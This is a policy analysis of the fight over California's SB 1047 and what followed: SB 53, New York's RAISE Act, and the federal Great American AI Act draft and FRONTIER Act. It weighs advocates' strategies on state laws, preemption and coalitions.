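Wiener's early consultations also suggest that much of what looked like agreement in 2023 was inattention. On the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* in 2025, he told legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein that he had published an outline of the bill about six months before introducing it. He texted the link to venture capitalists and technology executives but got very little feedback. He later sent around a draft, and some of the people who called it reasonable ended up opposing the bill. He had expected a typical technology bill, with some opposition and some negotiation.

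Politicians who mistakenly thought AI safety was uncontroversial were more willing to support it, and their goodwill may have helped produce the 2023 pledges. But that belief probably couldn't have survived the first serious attempt to write a binding rule, whoever made it.

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, offered another explanation for the hostility in July 2024, while the bill was in the Assembly. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), he described the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking," meaning that its members tend to act in ways that increase their power, whatever their motives. They raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, and try to prevent the release of some models and research. Ngo argued that outsiders can't easily check these motives, so they judge the community by its effect on the balance of power and push back.

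Ngo's list of the pushback so far included attacks on billionaire philanthropy and an accelerationist movement focused on open source AI. SB 1047 was not on the list, and everything that was had begun before the campaign against the bill reached Congress or the governor. If Ngo was right, the bill became a target of a backlash that already existed.

He wanted safety supporters to stop thinking it was their job to "ensure" a good outcome, because that leads them to try to control anyone who might spoil it. In the discussion that followed, he suggested that a proposal should leave part of the problem unsolved, and that most safety supporters should leave open source models alone. He also said he had met principled libertarians who had moved toward the accelerationists because both opposed SB 1047, though he admitted he had no evidence others could check.

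A reader who later reviewed the post gave it a score of zero, arguing that Ngo and his readers had badly underestimated how hard it is to keep a prominent issue from polarizing Americans. In the reviewer's view, safety supporters therefore have to accept some polarization to get enough attention to pass laws. This argument fits 2025 better than 2024, because the SB 1047 fight divided the technology industry and the Democratic Party much more than it divided Democrats from Republicans. The bill's author, the governor who vetoed it and the eight members of Congress who asked him to were all Democrats, while Elon Musk supported the bill.

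### What supporters would have done differently

Among SB 1047's supporters, complaints about how Wiener and the sponsors wrote the bill are easier to find than regret that he tried to pass it. Kohler and Klaus, who considered the bill a serious effort, attributed part of the hostility to its first version, which included arguably unnecessary provisions, such as perjury penalties, and unfamiliar legal language that might have had far-reaching effects on open models. Y Combinator also based its misleading warning about jail on the perjury penalties.

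Podcast host Nathan Labenz had similar doubts. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, recorded shortly before the Assembly vote, he said he would sign the bill if he were governor, though he had almost withdrawn his support when earlier revisions seemed to give a new state board too much power. He called the final version less ambitious but "probably better overall," and credited the critics with improving it.

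One of his guests, Nathan Calvin, who then worked for a co-sponsor, explained that Wiener had dropped the proposed state agency and pricing rules for cloud computing companies. Wiener had also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care," which the law already expects of most businesses. Labenz agreed with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had followed the bill closely, that it had become mainly a transparency bill.

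If so, many people had made up their minds about a much stronger bill than the one the legislature passed. Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that both supporters and opponents had attributed things to SB 1047 that were never in it. Starting closer to the August version might have prevented some opposition, but it would have left Wiener with less to concede in negotiations.

A little-noticed provision of SB 1047 may have kept Anthropic from clearly endorsing the bill. It would have required data centers to check the identity of customers buying large amounts of computing power. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* reports that this worried Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, while safety-minded Anthropic employees wanted the company to support the bill. On this account, Anthropic's lukewarm letter to Newsom was an attempt to please both. Anthropic had also made its own detailed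 objections, so Amazon may have had less influence than the filmmaker thought.

The filmmaker also met many startup founders at a party celebrating the veto and found them genuinely worried about open source AI. Transformer's editorial said the campaign against the bill "relied on outright lies." Transformer showed that some of the campaign's claims were false, but plenty of people had honest reasons to oppose the bill. Supporters who blamed the defeat on lies and billionaires were unlikely to win those people over next time. The filmmaker also interviewed Gabriel Weil, who thought the bill was too weak and wanted developers to be liable for harm even when they had been careful.

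### Ball's advice and Alexander's answer

Dean Ball, one of the bill's most prominent critics, was among the few opponents who gave safety supporters friendly advice after the veto. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the next day in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argued that the bill covered too much. It combined new liability rules with customer checks at data centers, an auditing industry, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. Only the liability rules had received much public debate. Ball considered the customer checks a major issue in their own right, and he took the lack of debate about them as a sign of how ambitious the bill was.

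He suggested splitting it into smaller pieces, and asked whether frontier developers should face audits, transparency requirements or whistleblower laws. He bet that if people put real effort into any one of these, "something sensible would emerge."

Alexander answered on Astral Codex Ten with a saying borrowed from socialists: "That already was the compromise." Wiener had weakened the bill considerably, and in Alexander's view the large technology companies had ignored the concessions and kept predicting disaster. He asked whether some hidden group of opponents would accept a slightly weaker version, and thought it was up to Ball to find them.

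Alexander also tried to measure how much the bill threatened the industry by looking at share prices. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose an average of about 0.5 percent after the veto, no more than the Nasdaq did. Since investors had given the bill roughly a one-in-three chance of becoming law, the veto should have raised share prices by about a third of whatever loss they expected the law to cause.

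That test could detect only a very large effect. If investors thought the law would cut Nvidia's value by 3 percent, the veto would have raised the share price by about 1 percent, which is within an ordinary day's movement. The result is still evidence against the claim that SB 1047 would have crippled the industry, and it suggests that much of the opposition was not about the bill's immediate cost. Some opponents, such as Anjney Midha of a16z, also worried that other states would copy the bill.

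### How opponents treated the next bill

Wiener's next frontier model bill, SB 53, provides better evidence on Alexander's question than either man had in 2024. Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that liability "didn't fly," so he began with what he considered the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster. He added transparency rules after experts appointed by Newsom recommended them. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

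Two of Ball's three suggestions, whistleblower protections and transparency, had become law. Legislators dropped the third, independent audits, from the bill shortly before the final votes, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

Opponents were much quieter than in 2024. Transformer reported that they took most of their objections to Wiener's office instead of publishing op-eds. They complained about needless paperwork, having to expose trade secrets and the patchwork of state laws. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Wiener had written to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July to ask for their views, according to the newsletter Project Liberty, and most industry executives stayed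 publicly neutral. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, saying it had considered the lessons of SB 1047.

SB 53 was also binding but met far milder opposition than SB 1047, which undermines the claim that any binding rule would have met the same resistance. Even Ball, who had called Newsom wise to veto SB 1047, was fairly positive about SB 53. He doubted that it would make ordinary people trust AI companies more, but added that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing."

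So some opponents would accept a weaker bill, but only a much weaker one. Wiener gave up liability and then audits, and some critics were still dissatisfied. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy," Calvin told Transformer. A Semafor column, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, asked how far lawmakers could go before the industry that pays so much of the state's tax began to leave. OpenAI had made a similar prediction about SB 1047.

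SB 53's easier passage doesn't prove that Ball's approach would have worked in 2024. Newsom appointed the expert group because he had vetoed SB 1047, and the group's report gave SB 53 an authority that SB 1047 had lacked. SB 53 also looked modest compared with the earlier bill. If Wiener had started with a bill that only required transparency, the companies might have fought that bill instead, and he might have ended up with less.

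Leicht had predicted that future fights would be harder. The next one in California was easier, though less was at stake. His prediction was more accurate in New York, where opponents ran organized campaigns against the RAISE Act and its sponsor. By then, as he had expected, opponents knew whom to contact. Both states enacted their laws anyway.

### Compute thresholds and other governments

Compute thresholds also survived the veto. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure SB 1047 used, and Newsom signed it a year after criticizing SB 1047 for covering only the largest models. The companies' reported complaints about SB 53 concerned other issues, so opponents seem to have made little use of his criticism.

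But the computing-power threshold now matters less. SB 53 adds a revenue test for its heaviest duties, and the federal draft released in June 2026 relied mainly on revenue. The veto may have encouraged this change, as may Midha's complaint about falling computing costs. A revenue test addresses that complaint directly, since a small company stays exempt however much computing power it can afford.

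It is harder to say whether the veto gave other governments an excuse not to act, because governments that drop an idea rarely say whose example they followed. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier model laws. Transformer reported that most leading developers except Meta had signed the European code by September 2025. Europe had passed the law behind that code before the veto, so the signatures show only that Newsom's decision didn't undo that law. In the United States, opponents of state AI laws could already quote a Democrat who had doubts about such laws, Colorado governor Jared Polis.

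The mood changed most clearly in Washington. Rozenshtein told Wiener in October 2025 that conditions had favored the safety movement for a while but had shifted in the previous six to twelve months. That puts the change between October 2024 and April 2025, starting just after the veto and including Trump's election and first months in office. Rozenshtein attributed the shift partly to events in Washington and partly to a change in the general mood. SB 1047 may have contributed to the mood, but the change of government affected policy much more directly.

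### Allies gained, and their price

Ball also warned safety supporters about allying with unions and actors. Late in the SB 1047 fight, Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, some of whom dismissed catastrophic risk but supported the bill. After the veto, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, asked on X whether people worried about extinction should unite with unions, actors and others behind one large AI bill. Ball thought this might succeed but would turn AI safety into "just another generic left-wing cause." He considered most safety supporters natural friends of technology and wanted them to stay that way.

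Mowshowitz agreed with him. He thought safety supporters could compromise with people who cared more about deepfakes or copyright, but should never back a bill because it was destructive. Alexander was more willing to deal with the left and proposed siding with whoever made the better offer. He was surprised by how fairly socialist magazines had covered the bill. Socialists had often accused safety supporters of talking up AI's dangers to help technology companies sell it, and he thought the bill had shown that safety supporters were willing to oppose those companies.

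The alliance that formed in 2025 to stop the moratorium was broader than the one Ball had feared, and it wasn't especially left-wing. In his 2026 essay *The Flood*, Leicht considered it very good at blocking things, but wrote that most of its members would never accept a deal that traded state laws for a narrow law on AI safety. He had also argued in 2025 that safety supporters lose influence within their own coalition as more voters come to care about AI, because their demands are so specific and other anti-AI laws are more popular.

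This is a real disadvantage, but SB 1047 accounts for only a small part of it, since the moratorium's breadth brought these allies together. Some safety supporters don't see it as a disadvantage. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argued that a broader base might be the only way for the movement to get what it wants. That is compatible with Leicht's point, because the movement probably needs ordinary voters to pass anything, and those voters will want other things from AI policy.

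Opponents of regulation have a similar problem. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, written in the fall of 2025, Leicht warned that accelerationists and safety supporters could both end up on the margins of their own coalitions. He wrote that the $200 million in industry super PACs was ready to "snipe away at safety advocates," which would force the safety side into expensive responses. In a later essay, *Failing the Future*, he wrote that the accelerationists' strategy of demanding that government leave AI alone was visibly becoming untenable. If SB 1047 helped create the opposing camps, it left both politically vulnerable to people who simply dislike AI.

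### Attention, and Wiener's own losses

Alexander was optimistic after the veto. He argued that safety supporters had shown they could oppose large technology companies, had made both sides state their views on the danger publicly before it became clear who was right, and had found that most Californians and most of the legislature agreed with them. He predicted a policy victory the next year or, failing that, the year after. SB 53 became law the next year, though it was much weaker than the bill he had wanted.

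His claim about public opinion rests on better evidence than the polls each side commissioned during the summer. Supporters and opponents agreed on the wording of one final survey, in which Californians favored the bill 62 to 25 percent. Wiener later recalled support in that survey as close to 80 percent, which is too high. He also admitted that AI did not matter to his constituents as much as housing did.

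Some people who welcomed the bill's defeat also thought the debate had been worthwhile. Bailey (2024), in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, called the debate an encouraging sign that policymakers were beginning to recognize AI's importance. SB 1047 made more legislators aware of frontier models, but its sponsors could hardly have achieved that without also making investors aware of state legislatures.

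The veto also changed how supporters talked. In a statement that day, Senator Scott Wiener's office still described the bill as "common sense" safeguards, the pitch Leicht thought the fight had damaged. But Wiener himself called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in "oversight of massive corporations." That language invited listeners to choose a side, and it was bound to appeal more to critics of big business than to the conservatives Leicht hoped to keep.

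Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that the fight was "exceptionally painful" and that some of his supporters had abandoned him over it. He also said that tech workers had stopped him on the street to thank him for his work on AI. The damage to his career did not last. In 2025, for the first time, Newsom signed every bill Wiener sent him, and a year later San Francisco elected Wiener to Congress.

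The veto became a problem for Newsom as well. In 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a cybersecurity breach involving its AI and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta became public, lawmakers and AI safety supporters raised new concerns about California's rules. Mission Local pointed out that SB 1047 would have given outside auditors a role. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Newsom's spokesperson answered that the governor had signed that law to deal with frontier AI and it was designed to be updated as threats changed.

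## Was the state route necessary for AI safety supporters?

When state senator Scott Wiener began work on SB 1047 in 2023, the leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities, but no American law required them to. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that the bill grew out of dinners and salons where people from AI labs and startups worried about relying on non-binding pledges. Attendees went to him because he represented San Francisco. Anyone who thinks the bill was a strategic mistake has to explain what other route its supporters had.

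### The case for starting with the states

Wiener said that in an ideal world the federal government would write the rules for AI, but "I'm not holding my breath." His main argument for acting in Sacramento was that Congress rarely regulates technology. He wrote California's 2018 net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favoring some traffic over the rest, and the state passed a data privacy law the same year. By late 2025 Congress had passed neither kind of law. Wiener faulted Democrats as well as Republicans, saying that Democrats had passed large infrastructure and climate laws when they last controlled Congress and the presidency, but almost no significant technology regulation.

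He has been right so far about frontier models. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. In the fall of 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before release, according to *Congress needs an AI framework now* (Knapp, 2026). Congress has not passed it or any other frontier model law.

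But other governments were writing rules too. Europe already had its AI Act, and most leading American developers signed the accompanying code of practice. In June 2026, the Commerce Department acted without Congress and used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who favors frontier rules, thought the decision might have been justified, but he objected that officials had improvised it from powers meant for other purposes and had given the company no due process. Supporters who wanted binding American rules that a legislature had debated could get them only from the states.

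The argument that California should go first because it hosts most of the leading developers is weaker than it looks. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued to Wiener that the companies' location was an accident, and that the next frontier model would affect people in Minnesota as much as Californians. Wiener answered that any company doing business in California had to follow rules that protected the state's residents. That reasoning applies to every state, and New York and Illinois have since regulated companies based mostly in California. The companies' location mattered more for whistleblowers because, as Bullock notes, most of the employees who might report a danger live in California, so its employment law covers them. Having the companies in the state also gave opponents their most effective local argument, that the companies would leave.

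Supporters also expected state laws to give them leverage. A company that faces several state laws has a reason to accept a single federal law that replaces them, even a demanding one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found some support for this in the history of preemption. Major preemption laws have typically been bipartisan, and Congress seems most likely to pass them after conflicting state laws start to multiply but before state regulation becomes deeply entrenched. But conflicting laws are rarely enough on their own, because the industry must also have a truly national market, in which the savings from uniform rules outweigh the benefits of local choice.

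Wiener's own examples count against the argument that state laws create leverage for federal legislation. California's privacy law had been in place for seven years when he complained that there was still no federal one. State laws can give an industry a reason to bargain without giving Congress enough reason to act.

### What survived from SB 1047

Wiener described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, as largely a transparency law. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to bring it closer to SB 53.

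| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish safety policies and follow them | Publish safety policies and follow them |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No, though the legislature's version had one |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
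| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

New York's penalties fell the furthest in the final negotiations, from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature passed. SB 1047 would have allowed the same amounts for a model that cost $100 million to train. SB 1047's requirement to be able to shut a model down, which critics called a "kill switch," was among its more controversial provisions, according to Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025).

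Developers above SB 53's revenue threshold must publish an account of how they identify and manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model before they release it. Smaller frontier developers have lighter disclosure duties. Both groups must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Wiener thought the whistleblower section was more important than people realized, because existing law protected only employees who reported lawbreaking, while SB 53 also protects some who report a danger that breaks no law. The public computing cluster is still mostly a plan, since the state has to find money for it.

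Whether publishing a safety policy makes a company safer depends on what the policy says. Wiener expected embarrassment to discipline any company that ignored safety. But Bullock found that xAI, whose founder Elon Musk had endorsed SB 1047, met SB 53's requirements with a document that described its precautions in cursory, general terms. California has no realistic way to demand a better one. New York's Department of Financial Services has some power to write rules under the RAISE Act and could ask for more, though Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise California software companies very closely.

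SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, included concessions from Wiener that satisfied most of the developers who had opposed the earlier bill, but not the investors who had led the campaign against it. Representative Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, quoted OpenAI as praising SB 53 for creating "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" and listed Meta among the companies that had responded favorably. OpenAI valued the state law mainly as a step toward a federal one. The investment firm a16z did not change its position. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, warned that SB 53 "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players," Project Liberty reported.

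### Did the earlier fight help SB 53 pass?

Wiener said SB 53 grew directly out of the veto, which led Newsom to appoint the experts who recommended its transparency rules. He said the group included two opponents of SB 1047 and one person more sympathetic to it. Critics had accused Wiener of listening to only one side in 2024, but they could hardly say that about recommendations from a panel that the governor had chosen and that included their own allies.

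Wiener had an interest in describing the defeat as a useful step toward a law, but the documents and dates support his main point.

SB 53 also had help from things that did not depend on what had happened to SB 1047. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, and Project Liberty reported that the attempt had united state lawmakers in wanting to keep their power over AI. Many companies were willing to accept SB 53 because it might lead to a federal law. Newsom also wanted credit for a landmark measure, and said, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry."

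New York is a rough comparison. It had no earlier veto and no expert group, and its legislature passed a stricter bill than SB 53, the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul then cut the bill down until its transparency rules were, in Bullock's words, "substantially identical" to California's. Two Democratic governors signed nearly the same law after very different processes. This suggests that the outcome depended heavily on what a governor with a large technology or finance industry would sign, and that SB 1047 mainly showed legislators where that limit was. The comparison is imperfect because Hochul had SB 53 to copy, and the RAISE Act itself descended from SB 1047.

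State laws then stopped getting weaker. In 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires outside audits, a provision legislators had removed from SB 53 the year before. Bullock thinks the Illinois audits are well designed but unlikely to work for long. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the law gives no agency explicit power to set standards, so he expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He thinks only the federal government has the staff and expertise to prevent this.

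### The offer of a trade

Once California had a frontier model law, AI safety supporters had something to trade. In the fall of 2025, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047, proposed that Congress put SB 53's requirements into federal law and preempt some state AI laws in return. Anton Leicht supported such a trade in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, but thought Ball was offering too little.

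Leicht expected both camps to lose influence as more voters came to care about AI, so he wanted them to make a deal soon. Supporters of frontier rules hoped instead to attach their provisions to popular laws about jobs and children. Leicht thought this would fail because negotiators cut whatever has the weakest support, and a union or child-safety group would not risk its bill to save a clause on model testing. A super PAC that could not defeat a popular bill could still get that clause removed.

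Leicht wanted strong but narrow federal rules in return for preempting a somewhat broader set of state laws. He suggested light testing before release, or minimal regulation of frontier companies as a whole instead of individual models. He thought codifying SB 53 would not persuade safety supporters to risk their alliances, because the law did not seem in much danger of preemption at the time. This is good evidence for the leverage argument, since opponents of state rules had to offer something more because SB 53 already existed.

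He wanted the early talks to be private. If a deal fell through, groups that had openly negotiated over preemption would lose their allies' trust and gain nothing. A group could express mild reservations in public and privately tell congressional offices that it would not fight the bill. He thought opponents of regulation had treated SB 53 in much the same way.

### The fight over the Great American AI Act

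In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the kind of bargain Leicht had wanted. It would have combined federal safety duties for large developers with a three-year ban on state regulation of AI development.

The safety groups' objections were mostly about what states would lose. Brad Carson, who leads Public First and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that state lawmakers had spent two decades as "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." He thought state laws on child safety and consumer protection did far more than the draft. Neither said a federal frontier law was a bad idea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had taken a similar view of the 2025 moratorium.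 In an op-ed quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, he wrote that without a federal plan, the moratorium would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop."

Leicht criticized the groups' campaign the following month in *The Flood*. He wrote that ARI's advertisements against Trahan ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. He thought the groups were betting that more state laws and more public concern would bring better offers over time. In his view, they had also bet on the broad alliance that stopped the moratorium by committing themselves to it, and that alliance would not accept such a trade.

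Leicht considered both bets reasonable. He admitted he liked the draft but thought it would probably have failed whatever the groups did. His complaint was that the next lawmaker who cared about frontier safety but disagreed with the alliance about copyright or labor might conclude that proposing a compromise would bring "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it." He wanted donors to pay for more safety groups with different politics, so that one group's strategy would not become the whole movement's.

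Bullock agreed with parts of both positions. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, because the Commerce Department could have set minimum standards for safety policies and licensed auditors, which no state could do well. He also wanted the federal government to start building expertise before it needed it. But he concluded that the draft as written would do more harm than good, because its ban on state laws covered too much.

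The draft would override any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, and Bullock expected courts to consider a law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court had held that federal law overrode a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs, because the ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate. Similarly, a state law requiring chatbots to be safe for children might count as regulating development if a company could comply only by training its chatbot differently. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against building AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and might override chatbot laws such as Idaho's.

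The alliance with child-safety groups could not have survived the trade. Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, had signed a letter with Common Sense Media and others insisting that federal help for children must not come at the expense of states' authority to protect their residents. If Encode had then supported the draft, it would have been asking child-safety groups to give up their own laws in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk.

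Some in the movement doubt that protections against catastrophic risk could become law without such allies. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress would respond to whichever organized groups showed up, and that AI safety supporters who stayed out of ordinary politics would have their concerns "left out." Leicht expects those concerns to be left out if supporters do join a popular movement, because it would drop existential risk in favor of whatever drew crowds. Neither view has been clearly tested. The alliance has repeatedly blocked preemption, but it has not yet had to choose between a provision on frontier AI and another member's priority.

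Bullock also identified the two sides' main disagreement, which was over future state laws. The draft's federal duties were stronger than the existing state laws, so giving up only those laws in exchange would have been a good trade. He expected most safety supporters to back or at least tolerate a bill that overrode only state laws on catastrophic risk. But the groups feared losing the power to pass stronger state laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks might be more obvious. They had good reason to value that power, because three states had passed frontier laws in about a year while Congress had passed none.

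### Seven weeks later

The draft's sponsors proposed the FRONTIER Act in July, with a much narrower ban on state rules. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large frontier developers would undergo a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would also have to hire a federally licensed organization to continuously assess their precautions. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or release if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day.

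Several people who had criticized the draft, or its treatment of state laws, praised the new bill. *What They're Saying*, a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction." Nathan Calvin of Encode said it was "meaningfully better" than the draft. Leicht thought it was "actually worth going for." Trahan's office chose the quotations, so they overstate the agreement, but several of the people quoted also listed flaws.

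ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* was less favorable. Carson objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the federal auditing market would take years to develop. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise liked the bill, also wanted state laws to remain in force until their replacements were ready. The bill gives Commerce 180 days to write its main rules, but rules alone would not produce qualified auditors. The sponsors had narrowed the draft's ban on state laws, but ARI pointed out that they had also removed its three-year expiration. ARI also noted that the bill offered no protected channel for whistleblowers.

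The best evidence for the groups' bet on time is that, seven weeks after rejecting one offer, they got another that most of them preferred. It is less clear that the advertisements produced the revision. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored both versions, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Detailed criticism like Bullock's probably did more to narrow a legal definition than ads about school shootings did, though the ads may have shown the sponsors how politically damaging the broader version would be.

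The evidence for Leicht's worry that the campaign would scare off lawmakers is mixed. All six members who released the draft sponsored the bill, so none of them backed out. But *FRONTIER Act* (2026), LegiScan's bill-tracking page, lists no other sponsors. Other members may have stayed away because of the ads, the industry's super PACs or the approaching election.

The two bills also show how state laws affected the bargaining. Bullock found that the draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from a privacy professionals' association, noted that the draft appeared soon after the Illinois legislature passed its audit bill, probably not by coincidence, and greatly expanded the same idea. Without these laws, Obernolte would have had fewer state rules to replace and no tested text to borrow.

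State laws gave the negotiators material and a reason to talk, but a new AI model seems to have made the deal possible. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support preemption. Trahan, the Democrat who finally agreed to negotiate, wrote that Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026 with unprecedented hacking abilities, had persuaded her to back a bill. State laws had not brought the industry fully on board either. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry groups opposed the draft, as did labor and civil society organizations.

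Mythos also fits poorly with Leicht's 2025 argument that neither warning shots nor movement-building would be enough to get frontier rules, and that public concern would push such rules aside. Within a year, this powerful model had moved frontier safety up the agenda in both Congress and the White House. He could still prove right about the result, since no frontier bill has become law.

### What the election did to each forecast

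Leicht had warned in 2025 against waiting for the midterms. He expected the campaign to make AI politics angrier and leave less room for technical rules about frontier models, and he doubted that a partisan bill could get through the Senate even if Democrats won. He also predicted that Leading the Future could scare congressional offices away from safety groups with a few phone calls.

The campaign was milder than he feared in some respects. AI was rarely the main issue, according to Smith and colleagues, and Leading the Future spent money against only one candidate, Alex Bores. Safety supporters also gained allies, including Wiener, who will join the House in January. But Leicht reported in July that the fight over Bores had led congressional leaders to advise members not to take any position on AI. If that advice still stands, safety groups will find fewer lawmakers willing to sponsor a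 bill.

Democrats will control both chambers, which helps the groups that wanted to wait. Knapp, who works for the Alliance for Secure AI, had argued in August that lawmakers and lobbyists were starting to see preemption as a losing issue with voters, and that Congress should not let it derail a framework with broad support. He also disputed that state laws were creating a patchwork, saying that Illinois had built on California's and New York's laws and that those states were setting a national standard. After the election, Trahan proposed overriding only weaker state laws, which is a much better offer than any safety supporters had received before.

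The groups still lack the votes they need. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will have to win over some Republicans, and Trump, who has demanded one federal standard since 2025, would have to sign the result. Neither Trahan's new proposal nor Knapp's idea of setting preemption aside gives companies much reason to help. The election therefore made it easier to block a bad deal but not much easier to pass a good one, roughly as Leicht predicted.

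Delay also has a disadvantage that election results can't measure. Leicht pointed out that the new Congress would not meet until January 2027, a long wait by the standards of AI development. If dangerous capabilities arrive in the next year or two, a permanent federal law with imperfect preemption might be worth more than the freedom to pass better state laws in 2028. Supporters who expect slower progress, or who think a disaster would quickly produce stronger laws, have less reason to hurry.

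The state laws will remain in force unless Congress overrides them. If safety supporters had waited for Congress in 2024, no American law would now require developers to publish safety policies or report dangerous incidents. Supporters would also have much less to offer in return for a federal law.
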